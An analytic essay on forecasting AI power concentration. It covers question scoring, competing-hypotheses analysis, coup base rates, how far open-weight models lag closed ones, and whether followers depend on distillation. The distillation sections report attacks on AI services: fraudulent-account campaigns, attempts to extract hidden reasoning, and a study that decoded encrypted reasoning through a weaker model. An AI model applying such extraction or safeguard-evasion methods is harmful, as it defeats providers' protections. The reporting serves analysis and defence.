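The score is zero if the price doesn't move, and it grows with the size of the move. We only see how the market responds to the answer that actually came, so a single score doesn't give the value of a question. But if prices behave like well-judged probabilities, the average score over many questions estimates the same value of information as the earlier formula.

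The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, equivalent to a price move from 50% to about 57%. Picking moments at random gave 0.007 bits, equivalent to a move from 50% to about 55%. Picking the best moment in each window with hindsight gave 0.129 bits, equivalent to a move from 50% to about 71%, but some of those jumps were noise or surprises that nobody could have asked about in advance. Only three of the eight models beat random timing by a statistically significant margin, and the tests did not correct for comparing eight models at once.

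More capable models wrote more informative questions, with a correlation of 0.90 between their scores and Epoch AI's capability index. Small differences in wording had a large effect on the scores. After the Louvre jewel theft, one model wrote a question on whether the French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another wrote one on whether they would arrest and charge a suspect. The arrests moved the market, and the first question scored 0.135 bits. The second question scored 0.002 bits because the charges came four days later, when traders had already reacted to the news.

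The same thing could happen to an indicator of AI power concentration. A question about whether a court has ruled that a company abused its control over a model might be easy to resolve, but observers could have learned most of the same information months before the ruling. CruxBench can't show which wording is better for power concentration itself, because it needs an active market in the outcome, and traders have little reason to bet on something that may take decades to settle. It could help with questions that resolve sooner, such as whether a leading developer will restrict access to its models this year.

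### Analysis of competing hypotheses

A forecaster who has several scenarios and some evidence but no numbers can use analysis of competing hypotheses, a technique proposed by Richards Heuer, who developed methods for US intelligence analysts. The forecaster draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and rates how consistent each piece is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). She then removes evidence that doesn't distinguish between the hypotheses, adds up only the negative ratings, and treats the hypothesis with the least evidence against it as the most likely.

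Removing evidence that fits every hypothesis is good advice, since such evidence has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Counting only the negative ratings is harder to defend. If an analyst rates five pieces of evidence 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 for one hypothesis, and 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1 for another, the method ranks the second higher, although most of the evidence favours the first. The method also does not include prior probabilities.

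*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested the technique on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half, chosen at random, learned the technique and used it, while the other half worked in their own way. Everyone had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 of the man's characteristics, and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives the correct probabilities for the four tribes, which are 46%, 31%, 15% and 8%.

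The method did not improve accuracy. Its users' probabilities were wrong by 26 percentage points on average, against 21 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Random answers would have been wrong by 33 points. The man could belong to only one tribe, so the four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 177% among those using the method and 154% among the rest. The trained analysts were much better at judging how useful each fact was. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with an objective measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the others, but this didn't make their conclusions more accurate.

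Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, help explain why. They studied the written work of the same 50 analysts, so their paper is not an independent replication of the earlier result. Only 3 of the 25 trained analysts used the tribes' population shares, compared with 13 of the 25 untrained ones. Only five followed the rule of counting just the inconsistent evidence. Nine of 25 trained analysts and eight of 24 untrained ones picked the right tribe.

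Defenders of the technique could object that intelligence analysts rarely have exact percentages to work with, and that the analysts in the study were fairly new, with 14 months' experience on average. Dhami and colleagues expect the method to do worse on messier problems, but they didn't test that. Their results still suggest an AI forecaster could use the table to pick out diagnostic evidence, but should work out the probabilities another way.

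Simple arithmetic helped more than the technique. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities by the smallest amount that made them add up to 100%. For example, answers of 20, 30, 40 and 30% would become 15, 25, 35 and 25%. This cut the average error by 35%, and averaging all 50 analysts' adjusted answers brought the reduction to 61%. Averaging reduced the error of random answers by a similar amount, so cancelling noise accounted for much of the further gain. But averaging also brought the analysts' ranking of the tribes closer to the right one, which it did not do for random answers.

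Averaging can't correct an error that everyone shares. The tribe problem also supplied the likelihoods, which a forecaster of AI power concentration doesn't have.

### Coups and democratic decline

Historical frequencies partly solve this problem because they are based on events rather than opinions. AI power concentration has no historical record, but people have seized control of states many times. *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists 457 coup attempts, about half of which succeeded. That is between seven and eight attempts a year worldwide, so most countries have none in any given year.

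Such a low base rate limits what even a good forecasting model can do. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, Goldstone and colleagues (2010) reported that their model could separate countries heading for instability from stable ones two years ahead with over 80% accuracy. Their category included civil wars and democratic reversals, so this figure doesn't measure coup forecasting alone. But suppose a coup model did as well, flagging 80% of the countries that will have an attempt and 20% of those that won't. If 8 of 200 countries have an attempt in a year, the model flags about six of them, along with 38 others. The flag has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the probability of an attempt from 4% to 14%, or one in seven. Whether that justifies acting depends on how much harm a false alarm would do.

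Overall accuracy can hide this problem. With the same numbers, a model that never predicts a coup is right 96% of the time, compared with 80% for the model with the flags. Anyone who claims that a model predicts AI power concentration should therefore report how many of its alarms were false and how many cases it missed.

The record of past coups partly applies to AI. It supports starting from a low probability in any single year, and the conditions for an ordinary coup may still matter if someone uses AI to attempt one. But every coup in the record needed soldiers and officials to obey, or at least to stand aside, so the past frequency could be far too low for a state with an automated army. The record also provides almost no evidence about how likely a company is to gain control without attacking a government.

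Gradual democratic decline is harder to count than coups. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) compared expert ratings, which had shown a global decline in democracy, with more objective indicators such as how often incumbents lose elections. The objective indicators showed little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. Little and Meng suggested that the experts might have become more pessimistic and so rated similar conditions more harshly. They also acknowledged that leaders might be weakening democracy in subtler ways that only expert judgement can detect.

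In *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, Knutsen and colleagues (2024) defended the expert ratings. They argued that the objective indicators cover only part of what democracy means and also require judgement, and that the evidence for growing bias among the experts is weak. The dispute shows that the two kinds of measure can disagree about a worldwide trend even with decades of data from many countries, so it would be optimistic to expect clearer results for AI.

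An index based on elections and changes of government might not change in a case like 80,000 Hours' Apex AI story, which involves no coup. A steady reading would then be about as likely with AI power concentration as without it, so its likelihood ratio would be close to 1. Experts might notice power concentrating, but if they expected it, they might also report it when it hadn't happened. One precaution is to ask them about specific acts, such as whether a regulator withdrew a case after a company objected, and to keep those answers separate from their overall ratings.

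### Causal models

The forecaster gave a short lag a probability of 0.7 under dependent catch-up. She can write out her reasoning as a small causal model, here with invented numbers. Suppose the leaders have a 25% chance of cutting off access during the year. Followers keep up with probability 0.9 if they have access and 0.1 if they don't. The likelihood of a short lag is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

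If she raises the chance of a cut-off from 25% to 50%, the likelihood of a short lag under dependent catch-up falls from 0.7 to 0.5. A short lag is then 1.6 times as likely under independent diffusion as under dependent catch-up, instead of 1.14 times. If she leaves the chance of a cut-off at 25% but raises the chance of keeping up without access from 0.1 to 0.3, perhaps because followers have stored many of the leaders' answers, the likelihood rises only to 0.75. She should therefore find out about the leaders' plans before she studies the followers' stored data. The model might still be wrong in a way that changing the numbers wouldn't fix, for instance if followers could buy access through a third company.

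Models with several events also need probabilities for the combinations. McCaslin and colleagues found that four events, considered separately, raised the superforecasters' probability of extinction by average factors of about 13, 1.9, 23 and 2.4, which multiply to more than 1,300. When the forecasters considered all four events happening together, the factor was only 10.7. Part of the difference comes from how the study averaged the answers, but the events also overlap, since a world with one of these disasters is more likely to have the others.

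Some of the numbers in a causal model will rest on almost no evidence, and a single probability doesn't show which ones. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends asking experts separately how strong the evidence is that something will happen and that it won't. An expert might commit 20% of her belief to a cut-off and 30% to continued access, and leave the other half uncommitted. The probability of a cut-off could then be anywhere from 20% to 70%. As it rises across that range, the likelihood of a short lag under dependent catch-up falls from 0.74 to 0.34, using the forecaster's other numbers.

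## How far behind are open-weight models, and how noisy is that figure?

The forecaster's year of short lags was a made-up example. Real estimates from 2026 put open-weight models two to ten months behind the leading closed ones, and much of that spread comes from differences in how people measure the lag.

### How to compute a lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag at release as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high. For example, the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scores 337 on the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis describes in *AI Trends* as an estimate of general capability across its tests. The first publicly available closed model to score at least 337 was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September,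 so the lag was 64 days.

The same method works for a single benchmark. *How far behind are open models* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, measures the time between a closed model first passing a threshold and an open-weight model passing the same one. The thresholds are usually set every 5 percentage points. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several in September 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 passed them 4.3 months later.

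These lags all show how old the leaders' scores were when followers matched them, but not how long followers will take to match today's leaders. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the Progress Index. No open-weight model had reached that score, so the lag behind it was still unknown.

Near ties make the lag harder to calculate. Suppose the best closed model scores 100 in January, 104 in April and 108 in July, and an open-weight model scores 103 in August. Closed models passed 103 in April, so the lag is four months. But if the tests can't reliably separate 103 from 104, the open-weight model may be as good as the April model, which no closed model beat until July, and the lag would then be only one month.

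Epoch AI favours the follower in such cases. It repeatedly resamples the benchmark scores at random, recalculates its capability index for each sample, and treats a follower as level with an earlier leader if the follower scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. It made this comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average lag of four months. The average would be six months if the follower's best estimate had to be higher than the leader's.

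### The estimates for 2026

Several groups tested GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, and its estimated lag depends heavily on the measure used. Z.ai placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, which would make it less than two months behind. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2. On cyber tasks alone, it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it.

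CAISI's overall comparison rests on 15 benchmarks and 35 models. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. On its charts, 400 extra points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to 91%.

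The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found two different lags using cyber tests alone. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on 70 narrow tasks, a lag of four months. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. There, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks.

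Two other comparisons fall within that range. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 after six months on tests of coding, web research and office work. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), by a developer who posts as yaroslavvb, found a gap of 3.4 months using Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

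Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November that Epoch AI had put GLM-5.3, the next model in the series, six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The article doesn't explain the calculation. The figure can't be the time GLM-5.3 took to catch up with Opus 5.5, because Opus 5.5 is the newer model. It may be a difference in scores converted into months.

| Source and date | Models | Yardstick | Result |
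|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May | Best open-weight model each day against earlier leaders | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months on average; 8 points |
| *How far behind are open models*, May | First open-weight and first closed model past each threshold | 17 benchmarks | 8–10 months on private tests, 4–6 on public ones |
| yaroslavvb, June | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | Intelligence Index, version 4.1 | 3.4 months |
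| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2; GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 | 15 benchmarks; cyber benchmarks | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against several Claude and GPT models | Narrow cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4–7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August | Kimi K2.6 and Opus 4.5; GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | Four benchmarks for AI agents | 4.8 months; 6 months |
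| Epoch AI, as reported by Tom's Hardware, November | GLM-5.3 and Opus 5.5 | Not stated | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.1 | Progress Index | 93 days (64 at release) |

The Tom's Hardware article also says that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind if American companies make distillation harder. I left that figure out of the table because it is a projection, not evidence that the lag has already grown, and the article doesn't name a forecaster or a method.

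### Why the estimates disagree

The choice of tasks affects the estimated lag most. On GPQA Diamond, a public test of graduate-level science, CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2 and 90.9% for Opus 4.8, so anyone using only that test would find no lag. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was significantly worse on this test than Opus 4.6, which is older than both models in Z.ai's comparison.

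*How far behind are open models* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with lags almost twice as long on private tests as on public ones. Tuning models to public tests may make the public estimate too low, but the private estimate could also be too high. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and faults in the hosting can lower the scores.

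Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, had even more uneven results. It scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws in a joint test by AISI and CAISI.

Estimates differ on whether the lag is growing. AISI measured 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so its later estimate of 4 to 7 months suggests that followers are catching up. Cloutier and colleagues argue that catching up takes half as long in each new era of AI, but they have data from only three eras, and the result depends on which model marks the start of the current one. Followers took 8.5 months in the previous era. In the current era they took 4.8 months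 if it began with Opus 4.5, but 6 if it began with GPT-5.2, which came out a few weeks later and did better on their tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that the lag has grown since DeepSeek R1 came out in January 2025. It counts R1 as having matched o1-preview after 4.3 months. Cloutier and colleagues count 8.5 months, because on their tests R1 didn't catch up until an updated version came out in May.

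Revisions to an index can produce a false trend. Between June and late November, Artificial Analysis moved its Intelligence Index from version 4.1 to version 5.0, which changed the tests and how they are weighted, so gaps from the two versions are on different scales. In June, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 and Claude Fable 5 scored 60. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported scores of 47 for the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. If these scores were compared directly, the gap would seem to have doubled from 9 points to 18, and the best open-weight score would seem to have fallen.

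In the notes to his online gallery of models, Raschka (2026) keeps the scores from each version separate and records the date he collected them. At the start of November, only 15 of his 110 models had a version 5.0 score. So few older models are on the new scale that it is hard to tell when the leaders first reached a given level. He used the Progress Index for his lag figures because it puts old and new models on a common scale.

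The scores are uncertain even within one version of one index. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, a score of 151.6, with confidence limits of 148.4 and 159.3. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scores 153.5, with limits of 150.8 and 161.4. The two ranges mostly overlap, so the treatment of near ties matters a lot. The average gap of 8 points has a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI's October 2025 edition reported a gap of about 7 points and three months, so the increase since then could easily be noise.

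A gap can also look different in points than in months. When the index was launched, Epoch AI found that a 5-point gain roughly matched a doubling in the length of tasks that a model could complete half the time, with length measured by how long the tasks take humans. By that measure, an 8-point gap means the leaders can handle tasks about three times as long. The same gap separates GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The lag in months is shorter than that partly because it allows for near ties. It is also counted only from when a better model replaces the one the follower has matched, so it leaves out the months when that model was still in the lead.

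When a leader jumps ahead, the gap in points grows immediately, but the lag in months doesn't, because it depends on when the leaders passed the follower's score. In June, GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.4 and only 3.4 months behind, even though the newly released Fable 5 already scored 9 points higher. A forecaster who tracked only the lag in months would therefore be late to notice a single leader pulling away.

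Published lags also leave out models that the leading companies have not yet released. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead over China for this reason, based on its author's personal estimate. A constant delay between training and release would make every lag too short by a similar amount without creating a trend, but delays vary. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, and they estimate 114 days for the model behind Fable 5.

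Measuring the lag also needs a rule for dating the open-weight model. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published the model's scores on two cyber tests but held back the weights for two weeks of safety checks. Using the announcement date instead of the weights' release date would make the lag about two weeks shorter.

### The lag grows by a day each day

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Both figures count from 1 September, when the leaders first reached its score, so the lag grew by 45% only because the second figure was calculated 29 days later.

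The lag climbs steadily until a better open-weight model comes out, then drops. Suppose a new best open-weight model arrives every 90 days and is always 64 days behind at release. The lag then climbs from 64 days to 154 before each release and drops back to 64. Two readings on random days will differ by 30 days on average. If the first falls just after a release and the second just before one, the lag will seem to have grown by almost three months, even though the pattern of releases hasn't changed.

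Measuring only on release days avoids this problem but can hide a real slowdown, because a developer's figure never worsens if it stops releasing models. Moonshot could become an example. It expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses access to overseas computing power, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. If each model were still 64 days behind at release, and no other developer filled the gap, the average lag would rise from about five months to eight. The increase would be real, because users would have to rely on older models for longer. A daily average such as Epoch AI's would show it if it covered at least one full interval between releases.

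### How noise weakens the evidence

Measurement error moves a likelihood ratio closer to 1. Suppose the probability that the lag actually widens over a year is 0.7 under a closed group and 0.3 under independent diffusion. If the forecaster could observe the widening without error, the ratio would be 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3.

Now suppose that her measure detects real widening 80% of the time, and reports widening 25% of the time when there is none. Let w be the probability of real widening, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. The probability that she gets a report of widening is

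P(report) = w × d + (1 − w) × f

The probability of the report is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.635 under a closed group and 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.415 under independent diffusion. The ratio is only about 1.5, which halves the weight of evidence from 3.7 decibans to 1.8. If she began with even odds, the report raises her probability of a closed group to 60%, whereas knowing for certain that the gap had widened would have raised it to 70%.

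Fewer false alarms would help her more than better detection. If the measure caught every real widening but still gave false alarms 25% of the time, the ratio would rise only to 1.6. A stricter threshold that cut false alarms to 5% would raise it to 2.0, even if detection fell to 60%. But a year without a report would then be weaker evidence for independent diffusion, favouring it by a factor of 1.4, compared with 1.6 under the looser threshold.

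Further measurements of the same year can only make her surer that the lag widened. A widening lag is only moderate evidence for a closed group, so the ratio can't rise above 2.3, however many measurements agree.

### How large and lasting a change should count?

A strict threshold has to be larger than the noise. Epoch AI's average changes by two months depending on how near ties are treated, and in the sawtooth example the choice of dates can change a comparison by almost three months. The lag can also vary widely over time. Epoch AI's separate comparison of countries found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

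Forecasters could reasonably ignore any change of less than about three months. They should compare averages over at least six months, Moonshot's usual interval between major releases, and use the same method and version of the index for both periods. The change should also last through the next two open-weight models to take the lead, because one weak or late release could be bad luck. The gap in points should widen as well, including on private tests. On Epoch AI's index, that would mean an average gap of about 12 points, just above the current confidence interval. These thresholds are judgements, and a forecaster who could tolerate more false alarms might choose lower ones.

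None of the changes reported in 2026 clearly passes. Epoch AI's increase from three months to four is too small, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's extra 29 days reflect only a difference in dates. AISI's narrower gap covers one field and rests on two recent models. The widening in *How far behind are open models* has lasted long enough, but it starts from the smallest gap in that analysis. By contrast, the forecaster should treat a widening as real if Epoch AI's current method gave an average of seven months for the first half of 2027, the next two leading open-weight models didn't bring that average back down, and the gap in points had also grown.

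## Does open-weight catch-up show independent capability or dependence on distillation?

Even a perfectly measured lag of four months would fit both followers advancing independently and followers depending on the leaders' models to catch up. To tell which is happening, a forecaster has to work out how followers catch up and how far they would fall behind if they could no longer learn from those models. We have a good deal of evidence, most of it from the American companies, that Chinese developers train on American models' outputs, but much less evidence that they need to do so to keep up.

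### How a model learns from a stronger one

Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, calls the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. In the original form of distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, points out that this is impossible through an API because customers don't get the information it requires. Followers can use only the text that the teacher writes.

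For example, a follower might send the teacher a programming problem and save the solution. It then shows its own model the problem and the solution, one token at a time, and adjusts the weights so that the model gives each of the teacher's tokens a higher probability. Training minimises a quantity called the loss,

L = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the problem, yₜ is the teacher's t-th token, and p is the student's probability for that token given everything before it. A token that the student gives a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss, and raising the probability to 0.5 cuts that to 0.7. After enough examples, the student can solve new problems in the teacher's manner. This step is supervised fine-tuning.

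In distillation, the teacher model can do more than supply answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, and that distillers may also use Claude to write tens of thousands of practice tasks.

Distillers most want the teacher model's reasoning transcripts, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. The answer to a hard problem may be a single number, from which a student model can learn little about the method, whereas the transcript contains the intermediate steps. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic's view that these transcripts are the most valuable data for distillation, which is why the company hides them.

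OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an experiment on how much the transcripts add. Researchers trained one copy of a student model on what customers can normally see, including the teacher's final answers, summaries of its reasoning and its use of tools. They trained an identical copy on the exact transcripts. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, the copy trained on transcripts generally did better on cyber tests after fine-tuning. But OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that after a further round of training, it was ahead only at the highest level of computing power tested, and the other copy did better at lower levels.

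Hiding the transcripts may therefore hinder a follower less than the leaders hope. The experiment doesn't show how a student model would perform without a teacher, because both copies had one.

### Why followers still have to do their own reinforcement learning

The further round of training in OpenAI's experiment was reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model attempts many tasks, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the steps in the successful ones more likely. The attempts have to come from the model being trained, since a teacher's attempts don't show which of the student's own habits work. Lambert notes that producing these attempts takes most of the computing power in RL, so copying a teacher can't avoid most of the computation. A follower needs its own chips, a large supply of practice tasks, and engineers who can run RL at scale.

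Distillation can still reduce the compute RL needs by giving the student a better start. A model that solves a certain kind of task once in 100 attempts needs, on average, 100 attempts to produce one success to learn from. If fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions raises its success rate to one in five, it needs only five.

That head start is useful but not essential. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 with RL alone, starting from a model that had only learned to predict text. The process was less efficient and the result was a little odd, but it worked. A follower could also pay human experts to write out worked solutions, as American developers already do. This would be slower and more expensive than querying a teacher model, but it would still work if the teacher's developer closed the follower's accounts.

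### Three ways to make up for less computing power

The leaders have far more computing power than the followers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. It considers whether a follower could overcome a tenfold disadvantage by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or learning from the leaders' models. Any of these narrows the gap only if it helps followers more than it helps leaders.

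Epoch AI thinks that the leading AI companies probably innovate faster than their followers. The leaders can run more experiments, and OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important innovations, including reasoning models. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Still, a shortage of chips pushes followers to be inventive, and DeepSeek has developed several methods that save computing power.

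Copying the leaders' methods can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that one of them, DeepSeek's R1, took about a tenth as much computing power as o1, although its figure for o1 is speculative. However, even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which would make little sense if they could just copy what works. The leaders can also copy their followers, especially from open models.

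Epoch AI finds learning from the leaders' models the most convincing of the three explanations. After DeepSeek used R1 to teach smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the largest of these models scored 94.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against R1's 97.3%. The gap was wider on the science test GPQA, where the largest scored 62.1% against R1's 71.5%, and the smallest scored only 33.8%. Based on these scores, distillation appears to have cut the computing power needed for pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) by a factor of several for GPQA, and by a factor of hundreds or more for MATH.

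Savings on a single test can be misleading, so Epoch AI also looked for evidence across many tests. Olmo 3 beat other open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably distilled from larger ones and have several times fewer parameters. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models are often worse at recalling facts. Epoch AI's "weak" guess is that distillation reduces the computing power needed several-fold, but not tenfold. If the reduction were fourfold, a tenfold disadvantage in computing power would become a 2.5-fold one.

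These explanations don't correspond exactly to the scenarios. A follower that copies published ideas still needs the leaders to develop them first, but it doesn't need access to their models, so this counts as independent diffusion. The distillation estimate is harder to classify. It implies that a follower that couldn't distill from a stronger model would need several times more computing power to stay as close to the leaders, and would be independent only if it could get that power from a source the leaders' side doesn't control.

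### Using a teacher and needing one

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of sending Claude over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot mainly sought coding and tool-use skills. DeepSeek sought general reasoning, along with answers to politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship. Anthropic concluded that the companies' rapid advances "depend in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

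The number of exchanges alone doesn't establish how much distillation helped. Lambert considers DeepSeek's share too small to have noticeably affected its next model. He estimates that the other two companies collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is far more than the 20 billion tokens of worked examples his own team used to fine-tune Olmo 3, and he thinks it could have meaningfully improved the companies' models. But he doubts that distillation was crucial, or that its effect would show up clearly in the lag. Researchers have often found that training a model on a stronger model's outputs unexpectedly makes the trained model worse.

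MiniMax's behaviour is better evidence of dependence than the volume of its traffic. When Anthropic released a new model during the distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Developers would have little reason to switch if an older model were just as useful. The switch shows that MiniMax valued the latest model, but not what MiniMax would have done without it.

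The campaigns continued after February. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that in July more than 4,000 OpenAI accounts sent 16,000 requests designed to extract hidden reasoning, mostly over two days. OpenAI said people associated with Moonshot were at the centre of the campaign, but did not say how many attempts succeeded. The article also describes Anthropic's claim that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days. If that is true, some people who thought they were using Kimi were getting answers from Claude, and any test run through Moonshot's own service, unlike tests of the downloaded weights, could have overstated what Kimi can do.

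According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, only one distillation case involved a model from Fable and Mythos, its strongest classes. The others used weaker models. If these were the only cases, followers that came close to Fable closed the rest of the gap by themselves or by learning from another company's models. However, Anthropic may have missed some campaigns.

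Researchers outside the companies have looked for traces of distillation in the models themselves. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* describes a study by a group from the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute and two other organisations. Companies send customers an encrypted copy of a model's reasoning, which the customers' software returns with the next request. The group exploited this by giving a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model in the same family, which wrote it out in plain text. They then gave open-weight models the first few words of these transcripts and looked at how the models continued.

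Researchers found that, for some prompts, Moonshot's Kimi K3 produced text strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and Inkling, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines, did not resemble Opus in this way. The researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". Kimi might have picked up the style from transcripts on the public internet or from a data supplier. In July, Moonshot denied creating Kimi K3 by distillation.

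Suppose the forecaster accepts all these accusations. If followers depend on distillation, they must distil, so the probability of these findings is close to 1. But followers that could manage without it would probably distil too, because it is cheap and saves time. If she puts that probability at 0.8, the likelihood ratio is only 1.25 in favour of dependence, which raises a 50% probability of dependence to 56%. Better proof that followers distil can't raise the ratio. To learn whether followers need distillation, she has to see how they perform when they can't distil.

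### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3

Two informed accounts of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 differ substantially. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports Anthropic's claim that Z.ai tried to distil Claude while developing the model. The Tribune goes further, saying that Z.ai extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models to build it. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters.

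Lambert argues in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) that distillation was not the main reason for the model's success. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai says it changed only the post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL). The company used more practice environments, a wider range of tasks and more computing power. Lambert points out that nobody can distil RL environments or the infrastructure to run them.

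Both accounts could be true, since Z.ai could have done most of the work itself and still relied on Claude for part of it. A developer would also use a teacher model's transcripts in post-training, so Z.ai's statement doesn't rule out distillation. Anthropic's February report describes distillers using Claude to write tasks and grade answers, which both help to build an RL programme.

Only some of Lambert's other explanations suggest independence. Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, so part of the apparent catch-up is due to earlier release. Z.ai also has reason to care about public benchmarks because they affect its share price, and it can concentrate on fewer uses than its larger rivals. American data companies have also been selling to Chinese developers, though Lambert is unsure how much, and the sales may include the same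 RL environments that the leaders use. A follower that relied on those purchases would be dependent under the definition used here, because the US government could stop the sales.

Kimi K3's weakness at exploiting software flaws, despite its strong coding scores, is also ambiguous. A model that relied on distillation might have this weakness. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, when Claude Fable detects a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, it passes it to the weaker Opus 4.8. Someone distilling Fable would therefore get many examples of its ordinary coding but very few of its hacking.

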